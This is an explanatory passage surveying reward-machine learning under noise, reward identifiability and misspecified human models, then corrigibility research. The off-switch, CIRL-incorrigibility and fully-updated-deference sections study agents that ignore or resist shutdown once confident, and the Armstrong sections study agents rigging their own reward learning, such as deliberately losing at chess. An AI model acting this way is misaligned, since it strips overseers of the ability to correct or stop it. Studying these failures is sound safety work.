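Even with the right events and the right rewards, some mistakes never produce a counterexample. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the coffee task in which the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office, with or without coffee. It predicts every reward correctly because the robot never reaches the office without coffee.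 The policy works in this building, but if someone opened a second door, the robot could skip the coffee and the reward machine would still predict a reward. Parac and colleagues suggest giving the learner invented episodes that the candidate reward machine would reward but that cannot happen in the environment. An earlier method does this for episodes up to a chosen length, but the right length depends on the task.

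### Uncertain events

JIRP assumes that the labels are always right. A robot with a camera will sometimes miss the coffee machine or detect one that isn't there, and the learner may then treat the sensor's error as an error in its reward machine.

A wrong label can also make the correct reward impossible for a reward machine to represent. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the sensors label a cell beside the office as an office too. If a robot carrying coffee enters the wrong cell and then the real office, it gets the label "office" twice and then a reward. If it instead stands still in the wrong cell for two steps, it gets the same labels but no reward. Because a reward machine reads only the labels, no reward machine can predict the right reward in both cases.

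Their algorithm learns the labels as well. It keeps a probability for each event in each cell, updates it after every sensor reading, and treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5. It then infers a reward machine from the resulting labels and the observed rewards. Verginis and colleagues proved that this eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that, after some finite time, the estimated labels are more likely than not to be correct. If the sensors are wrong in a consistent way that the algorithm doesn't know about, the second assumption can fail, and more readings won't help.

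The stored counterexamples also cause difficulty, because the algorithm labelled them using its old beliefs. According to Parac and colleagues, the method of Verginis and colleagues restarts learning when its best estimate of the labels has moved too far from the estimate it used for the counterexamples. They add that the method relies on repeated visits to the same state, which makes it hard to use where positions vary continuously.

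Parac and colleagues' algorithm, Prob-IRM, instead leaves the sensor model unchanged and accepts a reward machine that doesn't fit all of the data. They show how unreliable a good sensor can be when an event is rare. Suppose a sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. If 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, a tour of all the cells would give on average 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones, so a detection means only a 65 percent chance that a coffee machine is there.

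A single contradiction is then weak evidence against the reward machine, and a learner that had to explain every one would fit the machine to the sensor's errors. Prob-IRM samples several versions of what might have happened in each episode. The penalty for failing to explain a version is higher if that version comes up more often, and Prob-IRM chooses the machine with the lowest sum of complexity and penalties. It considers a new machine only when the average mismatch between its beliefs and the actual outcomes gets too large, and adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one.

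Parac and colleagues tested this on office tasks and on a game in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They set the sensor's confidence, the probability that its reading is correct, to 100, 90 or 80 percent. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. Prob-IRM mostly did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer in the office because it had to learn the machine first. The main exception was visiting four locations in order, where its results got worse at 80 percent confidence because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that treats every mismatch as a real counterexample solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

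Longer tasks are harder because each additional event lowers the chance of recording a successful episode without errors. If each event has an 80 percent chance of being recorded correctly, a sequence of three will be entirely correct about half the time and a sequence of five about a third of the time, even without counting false detections. In a separate test at 80 percent confidence, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to get worse at four, and did very badly at five.

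Finding the machine also took longer with noisy sensors. For the task with four locations, it took on average less than 1 percent of the training time with perfect sensors and 27 percent at 80 percent confidence, where the maximum was 75 percent.

When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. At every step there was a small chance that the sensors would wrongly detect both coffee and the office, which the handwritten machine counts as success. The chance of at least one such error grew over a long episode, and an error could end the episode too early. The learned machine was slower to register success. When labels are noisy, the machine that correctly describes the task isn't always the best one to train on.

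### What the learner loses by tolerating errors

JIRP keeps every counterexample and requires each new hypothesis to fit all of them, so it never returns to a hypothesis it has rejected. Prob-IRM can accept a hypothesis that doesn't fit every example, so it can return to one it has rejected.

Parac and colleagues construct a case in which the learner keeps switching between machines forever, even with perfect sensors. The agent earns a reward for reaching either A or B. Penalties totalling 10 are divided according to how often each kind of episode occurs, and adding a second rule to the machine carries a penalty of 6. Once the agent has visited both places about equally often, leaving out the rarer one adds a penalty of at most 5. The learner therefore chooses a machine that rewards only A or only B over the correct one, and it switches whenever the balance of episodes shifts far enough.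 The first few switches take one to three new episodes each, but the number grows to about 500 million by the hundredth switch. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, partly because a trained policy tends to repeat the same few routes. In this example, though, a policy that settled on A would leave the learner with a machine that doesn't reward B.

Noisy labels also give the policy some influence over the evidence. Prob-IRM treats each reading as independent, even when the robot stays in one place and the sensor repeats itself. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the robot's belief that it has visited the coffee machine rises from 65 to 96 percent after two more identical readings, although they add no new information. The policy trains on rewards calculated from these beliefs, so in principle it could get more reward by waiting than by doing the task.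 They report that the overestimation had little effect in their experiments. They also assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person supervises it, so the learner can still detect a policy that raises the agent's belief in success without succeeding.

### Random rewards

The reward can also vary by chance. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an office whose coffee machine has a 10 percent chance of producing weak coffee, for which the robot gets no reward. The same sequence of events then earns 1 in most episodes and 0 in others. A standard reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence, so once JIRP has stored an episode of each kind, no such machine fits both.

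They replace the standard machine with a probabilistic one, whose next state can be random. After a visit to the coffee machine, it can move to a good-coffee state with probability 0.9 and to a weak-coffee state with probability 0.1. To learn such a machine, their algorithm counts how often each reward follows each sequence of events. It treats two sequences as different only if, for some reward, the two frequencies differ by more than

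√(½ ln(2/α)) × (√(1/N) + √(1/N′))

where N and N′ are the numbers of times the learner has seen each sequence. They set α to 1 divided by the cube of the total number of samples, which makes the test stricter as data accumulates.

This takes much more evidence than a single counterexample. Suppose the learner has seen only two kinds of episode, in equal numbers. In one, the robot delivers coffee and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and in the other, it arrives without coffee and never succeeds. The test needs about 33 episodes of each kind to tell them apart. It would need about 5,750 of each to distinguish a coffee machine that works 90 percent of the time from one that works 80 percent.

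In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) use a different kind of reward machine to handle noisy rewards. Their algorithm learns the smallest such machine from the agent's exploration, and they show that it converges to an optimal policy in the limit. A guarantee like JIRP's is therefore possible even when rewards are noisy.

### Inferring a machine without seeing rewards

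JIRP needs observed rewards to check its predictions. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) instead infer the reward machine from an expert's behaviour. Their learner sees the events and how the expert acts after each sequence of events, but not the rewards or the state of the expert's reward machine.

The method looks for places where the expert acts differently in the same position after different histories. In the coffee task, an expert in the corridor walks towards the office if it has the coffee and towards the coffee machine if it doesn't. The two histories must therefore lead to different states of the reward machine. The learner collects all such pairs and uses a SAT solver to find a reward machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. Like JIRP's counterexamples, these pairs rule out reward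 machines with too little memory.

Shehab and colleagues proved that this recovers the true machine up to policy equivalence if the learner knows the expert's behaviour for long enough sequences of events. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same observable optimal behaviour in the given environment. For example, adding rewards based on changes in potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the learner can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether the expert's reward includes them. The result also depends on the expert being optimal in the sense the method assumes. A wrong assumption can go unnoticed because the learner observes no rewards to check it against.

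A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the labels as well, so the learner has only the states that the expert passes through and the expert's policy. It shows which data is sufficient to learn the machine in this setting. It also lets the learner query how particular trajectories would continue, so that it needs less data.

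## Formal results on whether more data corrects a wrong inference

JIRP depends on receiving the true reward. Often that reward isn't available, and the agent has to use people's behaviour to infer what they want. More data may then fail to correct a wrong estimate, either because several rewards explain the behaviour equally well or because the agent's assumptions rule out the true reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

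A reward function is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single it out. Behaviour alone never singles out one reward function, a basic difficulty that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a person might do.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because different reward functions can rank policies identically. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that, in a finite environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, adding potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

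The last of these can cause trouble when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button produces a prize half the time. A reward of 10 for the prize is then equivalent to a reward of 5 for pressing the button. If the chance of a prize rises to 90 percent, pressing is worth 9 under the first reward but still 5 under the second. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard methods guarantees finding the best policies after such a change, even if the learner's model of the person is correct.

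Other ambiguities disappear if the learner watches the person in more environments. Someone who walks to work past a bakery may like the bakery or may just be taking the shortest route. If roadworks make that route longer than another and she still takes it, the shortest-route explanation fails. But this reasoning assumes she acts sensibly on her preferences.

### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The learner sees the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward. Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee:

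| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most rewarding action | 1 | 0 | She likes tea |
| Takes the least rewarding action | −1 | 0 | She prefers coffee and always gets it wrong |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She has no preference |

All three rows predict her behaviour perfectly. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the learner can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

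Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that explanations like those in the table are among the simplest for any behaviour, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

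They also argue that the right explanation is much longer than the ones in the table, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of that effect for each kind of product. This part of the argument is a conjecture that depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, but the result about opposites doesn't rely on it.

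Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. One example would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out someone who prefers coffee but always gets tea. The Bradley–Terry formula is another. People presumably share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Because every learner needs such an assumption, the important question is how much damage a slightly wrong one does.

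### Updating when every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each observation. Enough informative data will normally lead the learner to the true hypothesis if it is among those considered. If it isn't, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so some false hypothesis ends up with most of the total.

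Suppose a user prefers A to B with probability 0.6, and the learner considers only two hypotheses, 0.7 and 0.4, which start out equally likely. Each time the user picks A, the odds in favour of 0.7 grow by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Each time the user picks B, they shrink by a factor of 0.3/0.6, or one half. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.6 × ln(1.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0585

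per observation, in units called nats. If the user picks A 60 times out of 100, the odds reach about 350 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Chance matters at this size, and in about 18 percent of samples the odds would favour 0.4 instead. With 1,000 observations that happens about 0.1 percent of the time, and typical odds for 0.7 are above 10²⁵ to 1.

Here the learner at least correctly infers that the user prefers A, but with other hypotheses it may not. If the two candidate probabilities of choosing A are 0.45 and 0.9, the same 100 choices give odds of several hundred billion to one for 0.45, and the learner becomes practically certain that the user prefers B. This happens because 40 choices of B are extremely unlikely under 0.9 and far less unlikely under 0.45. In general, the learner ends up with the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and that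 hypothesis can still be wrong about which option the user prefers.

The odds only compare the hypotheses with one another, so they can't reveal the problem. To detect it, the learner has to test separately whether the data are plausible under 0.7. If 0.7 were true, the user would pick A 60 times or fewer in only about 2 percent of samples of 100, and the chance of 600 or fewer in 1,000 would be far below one in a billion. The data that make the learner certain that 0.7 is the better hypothesis are therefore also overwhelming evidence that it is false.

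### Wrong models of how people choose

Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes in the learner's model of the person are harmless when data are unlimited. They assume the learner chooses a reward under which its model predicts exactly the observed behaviour. They then check whether that reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies the same way.

| What the learner assumes about the person | Mistakes that still give the right best policies | Mistakes that still give the right ranking |
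|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without a mistake |
| Takes an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value for the person's reliability, β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | No simple rule | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

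The exponential model is thus fairly safe for a designer who only needs the best policy. None of the three models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or how actions change the environment. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 per step and takes a reward of 60 now over a reward of 100 in five steps, which is worth 59 to her. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour and a discount factor of 0.99 values the delayed reward at 95 and infers that the immediate one is worth at least that much. It would then give her the immediate reward instead of something worth 80 to her. Further choices of the same kind would support the same conclusion.

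Under the strict standard used in this result, a learned reward is wrong if its best policies differ at all from the right ones. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies, but they did not prove it, and their later sensitivity results, mentioned above, give reason to doubt this.

### Better human models and smaller errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

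Hong and colleagues first prove that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, they add a strong quirk that affects only the exact actions in the data. Each quirk covers such a narrow range of actions that the divergence from the model stays tiny. They consider this case unlikely in practice for two reasons. Although each recorded action is the one she was most likely to take, the data may not be representative of what she does, because she is very unlikely to take actions that are merely similar. There is also no reason to expect a real person's quirks to line up with the recorded demonstrations.

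Their second theorem rules such cases out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate should never make a person switch from chocolate to vanilla. Then, on average over possible data sets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c measures how strongly curved the function is. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in a single parameter. A model with half the divergence has half the bound. The number of demonstrations does not appear, so to tighten the guarantee designers need a better model of people, and more data won't do.

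The theorem assumes that the data single out one reward, so it does not cover the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Its constants can also be very large. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a mistaken discount factor can cause. For a person with five possible actions, rewards of size at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 where the learner assumes 0.99, the bound is 500, which is so large that it gives almost no information.

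Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted, misjudged a spacecraft's thrust, or were still learning the task. In grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitated behaviour into the learner's model, the reward error fell steadily. Each task had only one unknown quantity, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments don't show whether this holds when a person cares about many things.

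The kind of error may matter more than its size. In Giles and Chan's *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), simulated people demonstrated a grid-world task while still learning it by trial and error. The algorithm inferring their reward considered 25 possibilities, so the right one started with a probability of 4 percent. That probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations when the algorithm assumed that the person's policy never changed. The algorithm usually did much better when it correctly assumed that the person was learning, even with one detail of the learning method wrong. For a person in the middle of the range they tested, the probability of the right reward was at least 20 percent under most of the wrong settings.

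Giles and Chan found that the earliest demonstrations misled the learner most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But with the right model, a beginner can be more informative than an expert. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

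### Options the person never had

The learner also has to assume which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If she keeps overlooking the cheaper pack, each purchase makes the robot more confident in this wrong inference.

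The simulations used grid worlds with lava, where a person demonstrates the best route from a limited set and the robot may be wrong about which routes are in that set. Regret is relative to a robot that knew the correct set, so it is negative when a mistake happens to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, but the averages differed widely. When the person's options lacked the best route overall, and the robot's assumed options included everything the person could do and more, average regret was 0.228. When the person also had options that the robot didn't know about, average regret was 2.059 and the worst case was 24.7.

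The extreme cases arise because the person's choice can be the worst of the routes the robot assumes she could take. Suppose only two routes are open to her, both bad, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that she wants long routes with a lot of lava, when she wants the opposite.

A robot's mistakes about which options a person considered can do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from the set they considered and the set the robot assumed, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Expected regret is therefore zero if each mistake is as likely as its reverse. They suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. But their experiments mostly used randomly chosen sets, and real people's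 blind spots are less evenly distributed. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot learned a poor reward, with a regret of 0.666.

### A claimed general limit

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims a broader result about biased feedback. In the paper's setting, feedback has a bias of strength ε in a fraction α of situations, and the learner has to distinguish two rewards that differ only in those situations. Gaikwad claims in the paper's abstract that this takes exponentially many samples unless the learner has an oracle that identifies where feedback is unreliable.

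The theorem doesn't show this. It gives a minimum for the learner's loss after n questions, in the worse of the two cases, of

(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ)

where γ is the amount at stake and κ is roughly 8ε². This minimum shrinks exponentially as n grows. If α is 1 percent and ε is 0.1, it falls below a hundredth of γ after about 4,000 questions. Nothing in the formula stops more data from correcting the error.

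The setup has a deeper problem, which is that its two cases can produce identical data. The feedback favours the better action with probability ½ + ε in one case and ½ − ε in the other. If there are only two actions, and the better one differs between the cases, the feedback favours the same action equally often in both, so no number of questions can distinguish the rewards, even with the oracle. This would be a stronger limit than the one in the theorem, and it would also contradict the proposed remedy. The tea drinker example has the same problem, because someone slightly better than chance at pursuing one goal behaves exactly like someone slightly worse than chance at pursuing the opposite. Gaikwad calls the document a working paper open to revision, and it has placeholders where the experimental figures should be. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument supports the same worry better.

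### Reading a written reward as evidence

If the learner's assumptions may be wrong, designers can at least stop it from acting as if its reward were settled. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for handwritten rewards by treating the written reward as evidence of what its designers want, as Jeon and colleagues also do. The agent infers which true rewards would have made the written one a good choice in the environments the designers had in mind.

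Suppose designers write a reward for a robot they expect to cross dirt and grass, and include no penalty for lava because they didn't think of it. A robot that takes the reward literally will cross lava whenever that is shorter. Under inverse reward design, the robot considers that the training environments contained no lava. The written reward would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it is no evidence that lava is safe. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that crossing lava reduces the true reward by 100, and the shortcut adds only 5, it should go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule, in which the robot plans for the worst of several plausible rewards.

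The method corrects an omission that nobody has noticed, which a literal reading of the reward can't do. But the robot must be able to represent lava as something that might matter, and it must know which environments the designers considered. It also has to guess which other rewards the designers could have written, and Freedman and colleagues point out that this guess can easily be wrong.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

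A learner might also detect that all its hypotheses are wrong. The clearest sign is a choice that they all rule out, though most mistakes produce choices that are only unlikely under them. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to some safe default behaviour when it observes a choice that its hypotheses rule out.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that measures how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person did. The robot estimates β, the person's apparent reliability, together with the reward. If some reward explains a push on the robot's arm well, the estimated β is high and the robot learns a lot from the push. If no reward does, the estimated β is close to zero. Every reward then predicts nearly the same random behaviour, so the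 robot barely changes its beliefs.

The same idea helps in the example with hypotheses of 0.45 and 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.9 probability of choosing A corresponds to a large reward difference in A's favour. If the learner can also lower β to about 0.18, that difference predicts a preference of 0.6. Under the other hypothesis B is still better, so the closest possible prediction is 0.5. With the best-fitting β for each hypothesis, 60 choices of A in 100 give odds of about 7.5 to 1 that the user prefers A, so the learner is now moderately confident in the right answer instead of nearly certain of the wrong one.

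Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, with both demonstrations and physical corrections. A low β could mean either that the robot lacks a relevant feature or that the person was careless, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't help when a wrong reward happens to explain the behaviour well, as with the flashy peanuts. Even when the method works, it only stops the robot from learning something false, and someone still has to supply the missing feature.

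### The off-switch game

Another way to keep correction possible is to make the agent willing to be switched off. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), such work aims to build agents that place the same value on shutdown or a change to their reward as people do, or that are at least indifferent to it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot would have this attitude. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when U is positive. Letting her decide is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as acting at once or switching off. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the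 switch, and if it thinks U could be positive or negative, it strictly prefers to let her decide.

People make mistakes, so whether the robot waits for a person's decision depends on how confident it is that the action is good. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, the robot gives probability p to the good case, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability q. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) on average and waiting is worth 10(p − q). If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4, so the robot waits. If p is 0.95 and q is still 0.2, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 7.5, so the robot ignores the switch. Waiting is worth more than acting only when p is below 1 − q, the probability that the person decides correctly.

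Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders, and sometimes overrules her, can serve her better than one that follows each order literally. But this depends on the robot's model. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked a feature the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this work on the danger of making disastrous decisions with high confidence.

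Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. At the start, a robot has little evidence about a person's preferences beyond her first few orders, so a robot with the right features should nearly always agree with them. If it would have disobeyed, it is probably missing a feature. The robot could therefore obey every order during a trial period and record when it would have disobeyed. The test works only early on, because later disagreement might mean that the robot has learned to recognise the person's mistakes.

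### When deference ends

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) challenges the reliance on a correct model. CIRL is another name for the assistance game. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of candidate rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch game, for example, suppose an action is really worth −10, but the robot considers only rewards under which it is worth 2 or 10. Under both, switching the robot off is a mistake. The robot can then explain the command only as human error, and if it also estimates how reliable people are, repeating the command lowers that estimate.

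Carey argues that a robot should obey shutdown commands under much weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of its software is correct. A guarantee that needs the whole set of candidate rewards to be right fails when that set is wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut the robot down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes an objection that applies even without a programming error. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to defer only while the person can tell it something useful. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from people, it will act on its best estimate even if some uncertainty remains, and the command to stop becomes an obstacle. With p at 0.6, the robot in the example is far from certain, but if it thinks the person's decision is no better than a coin toss,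 waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2.

One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what a person wants should sometimes ignore the switch. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, shouldn't stop because a small child presses a button. On this view, an agent can harmlessly stop deferring as long as its beliefs are right. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's objection for a correctly specified agent, but it doesn't answer Carey's. The learner that reached odds of 350 to 1 for a false hypothesis got there by ordinary updating on ordinary data. With that much confidence in an action's value, a robot would defer only to a person who made the wrong decision less than about 0.3 percent of the time.

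Designers could also give the agent a very broad set of hypotheses, so that the truth is more likely to be among them. This helps with missing features. But if the set also includes every possible planner, the agent can't distinguish a preference from its opposite or tell what a press of the off switch means. Another reply is that people's circumstances and wishes keep changing, so the agent always has something new to learn from them. This gives it a continuing reason to listen, but only if it expects people to know their new wishes better than it can predict them.

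The remaining option is Carey's off switch, which works whatever the agent believes. If the agent is right, a robot that always waits for the person gives up some value, which is 1.5 out of 9 in the example with p at 0.95 and q at 0.2. But if the robot's confidence comes from a bad model and the true chance of a good outcome is only 0.5, waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 0.

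## Formal results on agents that influence the reward they learn

The learners in the examples so far watched people, but an agent that acts while it is still learning its reward can also affect what it sees. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user types it correctly, so the algorithm has an incentive to tell the user the password. Their paper defines which ways of learning a reward create such incentives.

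### Reward-learning processes

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record is the complete history, h. A reward function R gives every complete history a total score. A reward-learning process, ρ, is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability for each candidate reward function, written P(R | h, ρ). The agent also has a prior, ξ, which is the probability it gives at the start to each environment it might be in. It knows the rule ρ and picks the policy π with the highest value

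V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

This is the score the agent expects under whatever reward function it will have learned by the end. A policy can raise this score by doing well on the right reward function, or by steering towards histories after which an easier reward function counts as the right one.

The definition even covers processes that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an AI that writes an answer on the ground and then treats whatever is written there as true. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases.

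### Banker or doctor

Their main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

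| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

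In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. To make this exact, write e(h) for the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The process is unriggable if, for every partial history h′ that the agent might have seen so far, the sum

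Σₕ P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In the first two rows, this sum is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. In the last row, it is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if the child asks the father.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment μ its own probabilities over reward functions, so that the agent's beliefs about its reward follow from its beliefs about the environment:

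P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Such a rule exists in the first row, where the right career is the one both parents would name, but not in the second. A family in the second row may have a mother who would say "banker" and a father who would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this family is still possible, so η would have to assign banking to it. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so η would also have to assign medicine to it. The choice of parent settles the career in such a family, but the child can't tell in advance which parent leads to which career.

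In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that uninfluenceability is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, while unriggability is like one that has no effect on average but may help some patients and harm others.

Neither condition requires the agent to learn the right answer. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, the process is proper, because the answer depends on facts that the AI can't change. But half the time the AI learns the opposite of what people want. A more careful AI might investigate which guard is honest and accept an answer only once it is sure, but this process is riggable. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the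 red guard is honest and would say "cake", but death is easier to provide. It can then stop investigating, or force the guard to say "death" before the AI is sure.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess. The agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, however, it can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins.

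The swap doesn't change the expected reward function. With or without it, the agent has a 50 percent chance of ending up with the reward for white winning, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose that, ignoring draws, the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99 percent when it tries to lose. Swapping then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

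The condition fixes only the average, so the agent can't make the reward for white more likely, but it can still make sure that it gets this reward in exactly the games where it plays black.

### What Armstrong and colleagues prove

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent can learn about its environment, but it can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. Averaged over everything it might see, its later probability for each environment equals its present one, whatever policy it follows. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function is therefore

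Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) × Σ_R P(R | η, μ) R

and the policy π doesn't appear in it.

The converse holds only in part. For any unriggable process ρ, there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a suitable set of environments, such that ξ′ predicts the same observations as ξ and e(h) is the same under both processes for every history h. Every policy then has the same value under both processes, so the best policies are the same.

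This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the child whose parents answer independently, Armstrong and colleagues construct this equivalent:

| What the parents would say | Reward function under ρ′ |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| One of each | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |

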